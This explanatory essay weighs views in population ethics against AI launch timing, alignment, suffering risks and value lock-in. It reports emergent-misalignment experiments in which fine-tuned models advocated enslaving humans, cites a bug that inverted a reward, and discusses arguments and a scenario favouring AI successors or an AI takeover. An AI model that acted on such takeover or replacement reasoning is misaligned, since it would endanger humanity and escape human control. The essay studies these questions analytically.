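In one of Bostrom's scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is five years away, and the risk of launching it falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls by about 30 per cent in under four months, by another 25 per cent over the following year, and then by 5 per cent a year, slowing later to 2 per cent. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50 per cent risk. If someone could also shorten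 the five years before AGI, people alive today would do best, at either level of risk, to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on the burst of progress that the model assumes. If researchers could learn just as much from weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry towards AGI. Bostrom's argument for having any pause late is stronger, because tests on a finished system can show whether to launch it. In another version of the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass each test nine times out of ten, so the tests mostly screen out very dangerous systems. Even such crude tests help, as long as those in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

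Bostrom lists many ways a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one later. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computers and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Governments might also build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep the system afterwards.

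He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but leads are currently only a few months long. A national moratorium could last longer, but if it exempted national security, it might push AI towards military uses. A strict international ban could avoid that problem but is the most likely to become permanent. He also mentions a short suspension agreed between the United States and China, with inspectors to check that the largest AI centres are idle.

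A temporary pause could also last longer than anyone intended. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. On presentism, a century-long ban would be about as bad as a permanent one, because almost everyone alive today would be dead before it ended, whereas on the total view it might do very little harm.

### When a delay is bad for the living but good for the future

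Suppose a company has a finished superintelligence and could spend a year making it safer before launch. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 per cent of everyone alive. If the risk is already low, nearly all of them would have lived if the company had launched immediately. On presentism, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.76 percentage points.

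On the total view, what matters most is whether future generations exist at all, and starting a year later makes little difference to them. The main cost of the delay is the chance that something else wipes out humanity during that year. If we assume that this chance is 0.1 percentage points, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than that. (Strictly, presentism should count this extra risk too, since it threatens the living, but it should also count the benefit of the year lived while waiting. The two corrections nearly cancel.)

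A delay that cuts the risk by 0.3 points is bad on presentism and good on the total view. People alive today lose the equivalent of about 38 million lives. But the delay also raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.2 points, which is worth +14.1 on the total view in the illustrative model.

The total view also counts the living, so their loss reduces that figure. The previous section assumed that each living person would lose 5 units of welfare through extinction. If those 5 units represent 40 years, then 1,400 years are worth 175 units, and the living lose about 6.4 in the model's units from the delay. The total view still favours the delay, by +7.7, and would favour it by far more if the future contained more than the model's 1,000 billion people. On negative utilitarianism or a critical-level view with c = 8, the delay is bad in the model because survival itself is bad. It could still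 be good on those views if it also made the future better.

Bostrom's model assumes that one in 40 people dies every year, so when the risk is low, a year's delay has to reduce it by about 2.4 points rather than 0.76. That death rate is right as an average over a lifetime, but it is more than three times the actual rate, because most people are young enough to have decades ahead of them. The model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay.

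Comparing three versions of the calculation shows how much this matters. Bostrom cites a simpler model by Binder that includes only humanity's survival. If other dangers have a yearly probability h of destroying humanity, the chance of reaching a safe future by launching at time t is e^(−ht) × (1 − p). That chance is highest when p has fallen to h/(h + r), which is Bostrom's formula without the years lived while waiting. The table uses his formula for the first two rows and Binder's for the third. The risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

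| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch once AI risk is below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the living, as Bostrom assumes | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Deaths among the living, at today's actual rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years |
| Other extinction risks, as assumed above | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

Using today's death rate lengthens the delay from eight months to about a decade, though both figures count only people alive now. The decade in the second row is somewhat too long, because these people's death rate will rise as they age. Discounting and a better life after the launch would also change the figure. Still, the choice of mortality curve clearly has a large effect on the delay, and that choice doesn't depend on population ethics.

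Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best from an impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live, if they made an existential catastrophe less likely. If civilisation could flourish for a million years, a thousand-year delay would lose only a thousandth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about 0.1 percentage points and nothing else went wrong in the meantime. Bostrom has not repeated the impersonal analysis for superintelligence and says he might never do so.

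The economist Charles Jones has reached mixed conclusions about similar trade-offs. In his 2016 model, people care more about safety as they grow richer, because another luxury adds little to a comfortable life, while death would end that life altogether. It can then be best to slow economic growth or redirect innovation towards saving lives. In 2024, he modelled how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. If extra wealth quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer, it is best to stop early. But if the AI also reduces ordinary mortality, people should accept much more risk, because they could gain longer lives, and those don't become less valuable when people are already rich.

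### Objections to counting only years of life

The go/no-go rule treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could represent the expected share of the population that dies. A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore imagined a deal in which 97 per cent of people die now so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

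Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when life expectancy would rise, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" on that basis. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that egalitarians may object to a deal that leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives. These are reasons to think the deal is worse than the gamble, but they don't make the gamble any better. His later models, which allow for diminishing value, also rate the two equally if a lottery picks the survivors, because each person then faces the same prospects in both.

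Many living people also care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out their wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. The paper discusses concern for relatives but concludes that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that this argument considers only people alive today, so it gives no weight to a wish for humanity to have a future. He also thinks most people would reject any serious risk of extinction in return for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

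Presentism could accommodate some of this, because it limits whose welfare counts but not what their welfare consists of. If a woman's life goes worse when her hopes for her descendants fail, then extinction harms her beyond the years of life she loses. How much this would change the best delay depends on how strong such hopes are, and participants in the discussion disagreed about that. Oliver Habryka pointed to policies on climate change and nuclear waste, which look decades or centuries ahead. Another participant replied that people are having fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way.

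Habryka also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under the go/no-go rule, any generation with 40 years left should accept a 97 per cent chance of death for a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years. If every generation were offered this gamble and took it, humanity would almost certainly die out within a few generations.

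Bostrom describes the person-affecting perspective as one possible voice in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions in which several moral views have a say. He thinks it is useful to work out what each view implies, but does not claim that this one is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but Häggström worries that AI developers will take the results as advice, and Bostrom accepts that people may well quote them out of context.

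Other objections apply even if only the living count. The model treats death as the worst possible result of a failed launch, but a powerful AI, or people who controlled it, could keep others alive in conditions worse than death. A small chance of this could justify a much longer delay if such lives were bad enough and lasted for centuries. The model also assumes that people will keep dying at today's rate unless someone launches superintelligence. If other medical advances cut the death rate, fewer people would die during a delay. In one scenario with a 50 per cent initial risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. Critics objected that the paper doesn't estimate how likely such advances are. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but warned that war, pandemics or a breakdown of order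 could kill many people in the meantime.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much the results depend on complete indifference to future generations. He recalculated the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the recommended delay rises from eight months to 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 and life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008. Immediate launch is no longer recommended in any case in Bostrom's table of delays, although waiting achieves nothing where safety research makes no progress. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay is at least 28 years. Even then, they could expect to live for more than 349 years if the initial risk was 50 per cent or less.

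## Is work on AI alignment or s-risks good on every view?

A pandemic that killed everyone would, as far as anyone knows, leave the rest of the universe empty. But if a superintelligent AI killed everyone, it might go on to settle space and create a vast population of minds, whose lives could go well or badly.

AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If an AI takeover would leave no minds behind, preventing it through alignment is much like preventing a pandemic, so the total view favours alignment and negative utilitarianism may not. If the AI would cause enough suffering, negative utilitarianism favours alignment too. If the AI would create enough happy minds, alignment could make the outcome worse on the total view.

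### What an AI takeover might leave behind

Gloor argues that a superintelligent AI would probably settle space whatever its goal was, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might create minds to help make them.

Gloor describes several ways those minds could suffer. Suffering may be linked to powerful forms of learning, in which case the AI might build vast numbers of sentient programs to oversee its factories or do its research. It might simulate the history of life in enough detail to reproduce the suffering of animals. It might also fight or blackmail other AIs, or civilisations it met in space, and one side could create suffering to pressure the other. An AI with no concern for suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest benefit to its goal. Competition among several AIs could produce more sentient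 programs than rule by one, because each AI would constantly have to predict its rivals and react quickly, and those abilities may be connected to sentience.

An AI that cared about suffering would accept some inefficiency to avoid it. It might run fewer or coarser simulations, and build robots that worked a little less well but were happy most of the time. Gloor therefore thinks successful alignment could prevent most of the suffering in a future that AI controls. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds can suffer, but he points out that even a 5 per cent chance would matter a lot because there could be so many of them.

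Suppose that, in the illustrative model, an aligned AI has a 97 per cent chance of leading to the mixed future and a 3 per cent chance of leading to the bad future. Expected total welfare is then 0.97 × 9,400 − 0.03 × 14,000 = 8,698, and expected suffering is 0.97 × 500 + 0.03 × 14,000 = 905. On negative utilitarianism, alignment is better than a takeover only if the takeover would lead to more than 905 units of suffering, and on the total view, only if net welfare after the takeover would be below 8,698. The table shows the value of replacing each of four invented takeover futures with the aligned one.

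| What the takeover leaves behind (illustrative model) | Total | Critical-level, c = 8 | Negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conscious minds | +8,698 | +698 | −905 |
| 100 billion minds at −50 | +13,698 | +6,498 | +4,095 |
| 1,000 billion minds at +10 | −1,302 | −1,302 | −905 |
| 2,000 billion minds at +10 and 100 billion at −50 | −6,302 | +2,498 | +4,095 |

Alignment is good in all three columns only if a takeover would leave nothing but misery. If the AI would create a huge and mostly happy population with a miserable minority, negative utilitarianism favours alignment and the total view opposes it, which reverses their usual disagreement about extinction. The critical-level view also favours alignment in this case, because each happy life exceeds the critical level by only 2 units while each miserable one falls short of it by 58. The average view gives the same signs as the total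 view if the background population is very large and has an average welfare of zero.

These figures leave out the eight billion people alive now. If each would lose 5 units in the takeover, as before, alignment gains another 40 on the total and critical-level views. On presentism, only those 40 units count, so alignment is good whatever the AI would do afterwards, provided that the delay doesn't harm the living too much. Thomas's wide, hard view compares equal numbers of different people, so it counts the AI's successors. If they were 1,000 billion minds at +10, the value of alignment would be −1,262 on his view.

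### How alignment could go wrong

Alignment research makes success more likely, but it also changes how AI might fail. Gloor worries that it could turn some failures that would have been unrelated to human values into near misses, in which the AI's goal is close to those values but wrong in a way that causes great suffering. For example, an AI told to make as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand and make as many minds as possible in conditions that do not reliably make them happy.

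Brian Tomasik, who writes about such risks on his website Reducing Suffering, gives two examples. In "SignFlip", an AI has a perfect numerical representation of what humans value, but an error reverses its sign, so the AI creates the worst future it can. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it gives them slightly abnormal brains that leave them depressed or anxious. SignFlip would be far worse because the AI would be aiming to cause suffering. Tomasik hopes SignFlip is unrealistic and expects that independent checks could catch a simple sign error.

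Such errors happen on a small scale. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped the hackers get into the campaign chairman's account. A typo that produced gibberish would have done no harm. DiGiovanni cites a case at OpenAI where researchers wanted to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximise them instead.

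Tomasik thinks that near-miss risk first rises and then falls as alignment research advances. With no research, nobody points the AI towards human values, so it can't narrowly miss them, and with perfect research it would have exactly those values. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether current research is before or after the peak. This isn't much of a reason for cautious researchers to stop, because AI companies want their products to do what customers ask and would keep trying to align them anyway, perhaps with less attention to the worst failures.

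Near misses matter more to someone who wants to minimise suffering than to someone who wants to maximise happiness. Suppose the future would by default contain a fraction *f* of the greatest suffering physically possible. An AI that cared about suffering would eliminate all of it, unless a sign flip, which has probability *p*, made it create the maximum instead. Giving the AI that concern then changes expected suffering from *f* to *p*, which is harmful whenever *p* is greater than *f*. Tomasik suggests one in a million for *f*, purely as an illustration. At that value, any chance of a flip above one in a million would make the concern harmful. On the total view, the same AI could also create enormous happiness. If the best possible future is as good as the worst is bad, and the default is worth about zero, giving the AI this concern is worth the risk as long as *p* is below one half.

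The threshold for negative utilitarianism depends only on a guess about *f*. If the default future contained 1 per cent of the possible suffering, a flip risk below 1 per cent would be acceptable. Tomasik reaches no firm conclusion. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who research these questions, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AI. He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than AIs with random goals. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least have an inhibition against torture, which a paperclip maximiser would lack.

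If a near miss is milder, the two views can disagree about whether to attempt alignment. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that a takeover would bring 5,000 units each of happiness and suffering, a near miss would leave all 1,000 billion future people at −50, and alignment otherwise works as before. Negative utilitarianism then favours attempting alignment if the chance of a near miss is below 8.3 per cent, while the total view favours it if the chance is below 14.8 per cent. If the near miss were 20 times as bad, these thresholds would fall to 0.4 and 0.9 per cent.

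Experiments suggest that small faults in training can have an effect similar to flipping the sign of an AI system's values, although present systems don't contain a formula for human values with a sign that could flip. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises several of these experiments in *Research*, its list of publications. In one, Betley and colleagues gave language models extra training on insecure computer code, and the models then said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and found it in as many as half of the responses in some tests. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture led to misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

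These results support part of the near-miss argument, because the faulty training made the models malicious rather than random. They are much weaker evidence about SignFlip, because the models sometimes acted normally, and a chatbot that recommends cruelty in some conversations is very different from an AI with a stable plan to cause as much suffering as it can.

### Cruel controllers, careless controllers and threats

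Even a perfectly aligned AI could lead to terrible suffering if the people who controlled it were cruel or careless. Gloor imagines rulers with a hateful ideology, or an extreme libertarian settlement that gives everyone, including a few sadists, a vast share of space to use as they like. Carelessness seems more likely to him. People might enjoy video games with sentient characters or simulations of wild nature without thinking about how the creatures in them feel. Since people value living things, an AI that shared their values might create more such creatures than an AI with random goals.

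In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) give this problem its own category, "Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values", alongside human misuse and misaligned AI. They argue that alignment with present-day values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. Such an AI might, for example, continue factory farming.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human dictator with an obedient AI could be worse than an AI in charge. He argues that humans often fall far short of their own moral standards, while current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He acknowledges that future systems will have more training aimed at economic output, which could make them less nice. Emergent misalignment is another reason for doubt,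 since it shows how easily a little extra training can undo a model's good behavior. If Davidson is right, though, a technique that makes AI obey whoever owns it could be harmful on both the total view and suffering-focused views, unless something else stops people from seizing power.

Another danger would arise only if alignment succeeded. A rival AI might threaten to create suffering unless the aligned AI handed over its resources. This threat wouldn't work on a paperclip maximiser, because it wouldn't care about the suffering. Gloor expects such threats only in a world with several powerful AIs, or if an aligned AI met an alien one in space.

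From a suffering-focused point of view, Gloor judges that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take particular care to avoid them. He favours AIs that people can correct, and would rather early systems were not built to represent human values in full. A more limited AI could first help stabilise the world and prevent arms races, leaving time to get the rest right. He is especially positive about AI policy that keeps development careful and cooperative. Gloor last updated this assessment in 2021, before the experiments on emergent misalignment, and it rests on judgement rather than estimated probabilities. The near-miss argument is less of an obstacle for the total view, but alignment work faces a different doubt there.

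### Could AI successors have good lives?

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that technical alignment work may be approximately neutral on the total view. On that view, only everyone's total welfare matters, not whose preferences an AI has. A civilisation of AIs that replaced humanity would pursue its own aims and might be satisfied when it achieved them. Alignment would change those aims, but that alone would not increase total welfare.

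One reply is that AIs with strange goals would probably not be conscious. Barnett sees no reason to expect this. An AI could get conscious satisfaction from making paperclips, much as a person can from owning a luxury watch, and that satisfaction wouldn't be worthless just because the goal is odd. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may not be especially rare. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a sophisticated AI could do whether or not it was aligned. He also doubts that unaligned AIs would be very alien, since developers train them largely on human writing.

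Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks this kind of sympathy comes from picturing AIs as our children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, in which case the successor might be an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to maximise its profit. Barnett answers that even such a civilisation might contain conscious minds. That is true, but the total view would favour it only if those minds were also happy, and the sentient programs that Gloor describes might not be.

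Some evidence suggests that present models have something like preferences of their own. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety report that language models have an internal structure that separates states they treat as good for them from states they treat as bad. This structure affects their behaviour and is more coherent in larger models. That might be enough for them to have welfare on a theory that counts satisfied preferences even without consciousness. The finding doesn't establish whether the models feel anything, and it is even weaker evidence about whether a future AI civilisation would be happy.

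A better reply to Barnett is that people with human values are more likely to create happy minds on purpose. He thinks this is stronger than the argument about consciousness but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and humans mostly create sentient beings for some further purpose, such as food. Many people would also rather preserve wild nature than replace it with data centres full of happy minds. If most future resources went on ordinary consumption, the number of conscious AIs would depend mainly on whether they were cheaper to run than unconscious ones, and that would be much the same whether or not AI was aligned.

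But typical consumers might matter little on the total view. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued, minds created purely to be happy could contain far more happiness than minds created to work. If even 1 per cent of the aligned future's resources went to people who wanted to create such happy minds, those people might produce most of that future's value. Barnett's comparison then depends on how many such altruists there would be among humans and among unaligned AIs. Nobody knows, though some humans are already altruists of this kind.

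A future with aligned AI could also include AI minds that matter morally. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", minds that could get much more welfare than humans from the same resources. They describe a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to such minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. This would be almost as good on the total view as giving the AIs everything, and people now alive could keep their lives. If an aligned society would accept a compromise like this, the prospect of happy AIs is not a reason to let a takeover happen.

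*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, objects even to this compromise. It argues that supporters of the total view would choose AIs over humans if they had to choose, and that people with such views have influence at the leading AI companies. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. In the essay's main scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarian employees who think this would sacrifice too much future happiness release an AI that can take over.

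The essay is right that the total view could recommend this in principle. In the table above, replacing humanity with 1,000 billion minds at +10 is a gain even after subtracting the 40 units that the living would lose. But the recommendation requires confidence that the AIs would be conscious and happy, and that an aligned society would not create similar minds itself. Someone who accepted the total view but doubted any of these would have a strong reason to wait, because nobody could undo human extinction if the AIs turned out to feel nothing.

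An article in Forethought's newsletter defends handing control to AIs that reflect carefully on philosophy. It argues that if there are objective moral truths, we have reason to follow them even where they conflict with what we want, and that if there are none, the AIs will develop an improved version of human values. The proposal could be attractive on several views of population ethics because it doesn't assume that any of them is correct. But it works only if the AIs reflect in a way we would respect and act on their conclusions, which requires a large part of alignment to have already succeeded.

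Barnett still thinks alignment is worth pursuing, for reasons outside the impartial total view. An AI that shared human preferences would almost certainly want to keep humans alive, which matters to people alive today and to anyone who values the human species for its own sake.

### Reducing suffering without shrinking the future

DiGiovanni argues that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. People in control of an aligned AI could still be malicious or indifferent to digital minds, and developers can rule out some of the worst behaviour without making an AI share all of our values. A misaligned AI that had no tendency towards spite and could avoid wars might still kill everyone, but it would be less likely to create suffering deliberately.

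Whether this work is good on other views depends on how it prevents the suffering. Gloor imagines a nearly ideal future in which some problem makes part of the population miserable. Nearly everyone would want to solve the problem, but a solution that also removed everyone else's happiness would be good only on strongly suffering-focused views. The next table applies this to the illustrative model's mixed future, in which 990 billion people have welfare +10 and 10 billion have −50.

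| Change to the mixed future (illustrative model) | Total | Critical-level, c = 8 | Negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the 10 billion miserable lives to +10 | +600 | +600 | +500 |
| Prevent only the 10 billion miserable lives | +500 | +580 | +500 |
| Prevent all 1,000 billion lives | −9,400 | −1,400 | +500 |

Negative utilitarianism gives all three changes the same value, so a negative utilitarian loses nothing by choosing one that other people can accept, if it is equally feasible.

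**Preventing malice and near misses.** Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's current research is on personas, which its *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes as groups of traits that tend to occur together in a model. A model that learns one bad habit may take on the other traits of a malicious persona, which would explain emergent misalignment. The group is especially interested in sadism, spite and a desire to punish, since an AI with these traits might cause suffering for its own sake. In work not yet published, the group tested whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other settings.

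One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. When developers have to train a model on examples that contain an unwanted trait, they add an instruction that asks for the trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model. The instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its character in general. In one test, researchers trained a model on answers in all-caps Spanish, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but kept the capitals. According to the group's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, Anthropic later found that the technique also prevents misalignment from learning to cheat on tasks. Prompts similar to the original instruction can bring the trait back, but researchers have reduced this problem by training on clearly safe examples with different prompts.

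In the illustrative model, such research moves probability from the bad future to the mixed one, which is good on the total, critical-level and negative utilitarian views. *A Case for Model Persona Research* says that this research probably reduces existential risk as well as s-risk. Reducing existential risk could be bad on the negative utilitarian view because it makes survival more likely, but the model's earlier figures suggest that a fairly small improvement in the quality of the future would make up for this.

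Tomasik recommends research on what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls separation from hyperexistential risk, which means designing an AI so that a small error can't make it produce something worse than extinction. If an AI knows how to cure a disease but has no full representation of human values, a sign flip in its goal can't make it pursue the opposite of those values. On the total view, such caution causes a loss if it delays or weakens an AI that would have created a great deal of happiness. The loss is small if the limited system is only a first step.

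**Making conflict less harmful.** Two AIs might each bind themselves to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either could check what the other had done, and then have to fight over it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, discusses changes to how AIs bargain that would leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. One such change is a simulated conflict. If bargaining fails, the parties agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. (The simulation would have to be crude enough not to contain minds that suffer.)

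Another is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The designers of an AI give it an additional, otherwise pointless goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. Suppose that an AI cares about people and its designers also make it hate a certain kind of metal sphere. A rival that wants to pressure it will now threaten to make spheres rather than to torture people. The AI gives in exactly as often as before, but if the rival carries out the threat, it only makes harmless spheres.

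Both measures are meant to leave each side's demands unchanged, so they shouldn't make conflict more likely or either side easier to exploit. But an AI that expects to lose little in a conflict may demand more, and its rivals may then refuse to take part. DiGiovanni is studying what assurances would prevent this. He expects advanced AIs to adopt such methods by default, but fears that early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it.

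Since these methods change what happens when negotiations break down, not who settles space, they seem good on almost every view that counts future minds. They could increase suffering, though, because avoiding a real war saves resources, and whoever keeps them might use them to support more minds, some of which would suffer. A negative utilitarian would have to weigh this against the suffering that the war or the threats would have caused.

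**Concern for digital minds.** DiGiovanni divides s-risks into agential ones, which someone causes on purpose, incidental ones, which are side effects of pursuing some other aim, and natural ones, which occur without anyone's involvement. Greater concern for digital minds would mainly reduce the incidental kind, such as the mass exploitation of sentient programs. If people cared enough to make these programs comfortable, there would be just as many of them, but they would suffer less.

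Such concern could also change how many minds there are, because people who value digital minds or animals for their own sake may want to create more of them, and some would have miserable lives. Tomasik points out that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so it might be possible to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. If a near-miss AI had learned to care about cows, it might create a larger population with more total suffering than an AI that cared only about humans. On the total view, creating more minds is good if their lives are good on average. A suffering-focused advocate would want to promote the idea that one must not make a mind suffer, but not the idea that more minds are better.

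### Preventing space settlement

The simplest way to prevent suffering in space is not to settle it. Suppose that, in the illustrative model, a ban on settlement would cut the population of both surviving futures to 1 per cent of its size, leaving the mixture of lives and the original 10 per cent chance of the bad future unchanged. The ban would reduce expected suffering by about 1,832 units and expected welfare by about 6,989. Negative utilitarianism favours the ban, and the total view strongly opposes it. A critical-level view with c = 8 also favours the ban, by 931, because it counts survival as a loss at those odds. Presentism is indifferent unless the ban affects people now alive.

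Either verdict could change if the facts were different. If the chance of the bad future were above about 40 per cent, the total view would also favour the ban. A negative utilitarian might oppose the ban if humans could relieve natural suffering on other planets, or if less compassionate aliens would otherwise take over the same regions. DiGiovanni therefore thinks it is safer to make future settlers more willing to help than to make settlement more likely.

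A similar disagreement applies to misaligned AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that if an AI is misaligned, it would be better for it to be indifferent than malicious, and better for it to stay on Earth than to settle space. Indifference is better than malice on almost every view. But if Barnett is right that unaligned AIs could have good lives, keeping them on Earth would prevent a great deal of happiness, which would be a harm on the total view.

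### Are the worst outcomes too unlikely to take priority?

Someone can agree that s-risk work is good and still think other work is much more important. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem far less likely than human extinction. Nobody has observed suffering on that scale, and few agents want to create suffering for its own sake. On the total view, if the future is likely to be very good, it may be better to work on preventing extinction.

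The probability of a bad future limits how much that risk can be reduced. In the illustrative model, moving one percentage point from the bad future to the mixed one is worth +234 on the total view, more than three times as much as moving a point from extinction to survival. But if the bad future's probability were 0.1 per cent, eliminating it would be worth 23.4. Survival would also be worth more in that case, so eliminating the bad future would be worth a quarter as much as reducing extinction risk by one point. For the two to be equal, the bad future would need a value of about −83,700 instead of −14,000. A future that bad is conceivable, but anyone who relies on it needs some reason to think its probability is even 0.1 per cent.

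Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. This claim is easier to reconcile with DiGiovanni's concession if "s-risk" covers more than the very worst cases. Even the mixed future counts as an s-risk on Gloor's broad definition, so the probability of an s-risk given survival is 100 per cent in the model. However, most of that probability is for a future that is excellent on the total view.

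Those who prioritise suffering have a separate reason to focus on the worst cases. In the model, moving one point of probability from the bad future to the mixed one prevents 135 units of suffering, while moving one point from the mixed future to a paradise without suffering prevents only 5. Gloor adds that disasters can happen in many ways, and that people tend to underestimate the combined probability of events that each seem unlikely.

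The case for s-risk work on the total view also depends on how much it can achieve. DiGiovanni suggests that avoiding a few terrible outcomes may be easier than solving alignment completely or ensuring a wonderful future, and that the best opportunities may still be available because so few people have looked for them. The field is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. But a problem can be neglected because it is hard to make progress on, and much of the group's work still aims to find out which interventions might backfire.

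## Is preventing value lock-in good on every view?

Alignment affects which goals a powerful AI will have. Lock-in would make those goals, or the institutions built around them, close to permanent. Whether preventing lock-in is good depends on what would otherwise become permanent. Prevention would leave later generations free to choose, which may appeal to nearly everyone, but an open future could also go badly.

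### How AI could make values permanent

Past rulers and movements lost control of the future because people died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not set up institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove these limits by making it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

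Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how this might work. Suppose a dominant state wants to enforce a constitution permanently. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and gives it authority over an army and police force of AIs and robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all. The working copies will change as they learn, so the state regularly reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. The state could also ask the original what the constitution means, much as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant by the US Constitution.

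Such a regime would not need human successors, who might hold different views. Its rulers might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to approve of them. People might alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

Rival states and new inventions have often brought down regimes, but a world government would have no rivals, and a civilisation that had already discovered every important technology would have no important inventions left to disrupt it. Star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first can keep them. A regime would not need all these advantages at the start. If it could secure its power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

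These are arguments that lock-in is possible, and they assume that someone has largely solved alignment. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, doubts that anyone can predictably shape the distant future, because the effects of most actions fade within centuries or even years. She adds that AGI would bring very rapid technological change, which has often upset the balance of power. But she concedes that intuitions about ordinary history may be a poor guide to a world with superintelligence. Forethought estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement, and no historical record could confirm it.

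### What an open future is worth

Someone worried about lock-in could try to prevent all lock-in, prevent a particular bad form of it, or influence which values become permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests measures of each kind. Treaties on space or digital minds could lapse unless governments renewed them, and a temporary ban could stop anyone from claiming space resources too early. If some lock-in is coming anyway, spreading control of AGI among several countries and companies might lead to a better one.

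Let O be the expected value of an open future, and L the value of the future that a lock-in would make permanent. Preventing the lock-in is worth O − L. Replacing one lock-in with another is worth the difference between their values, which does not depend on O.

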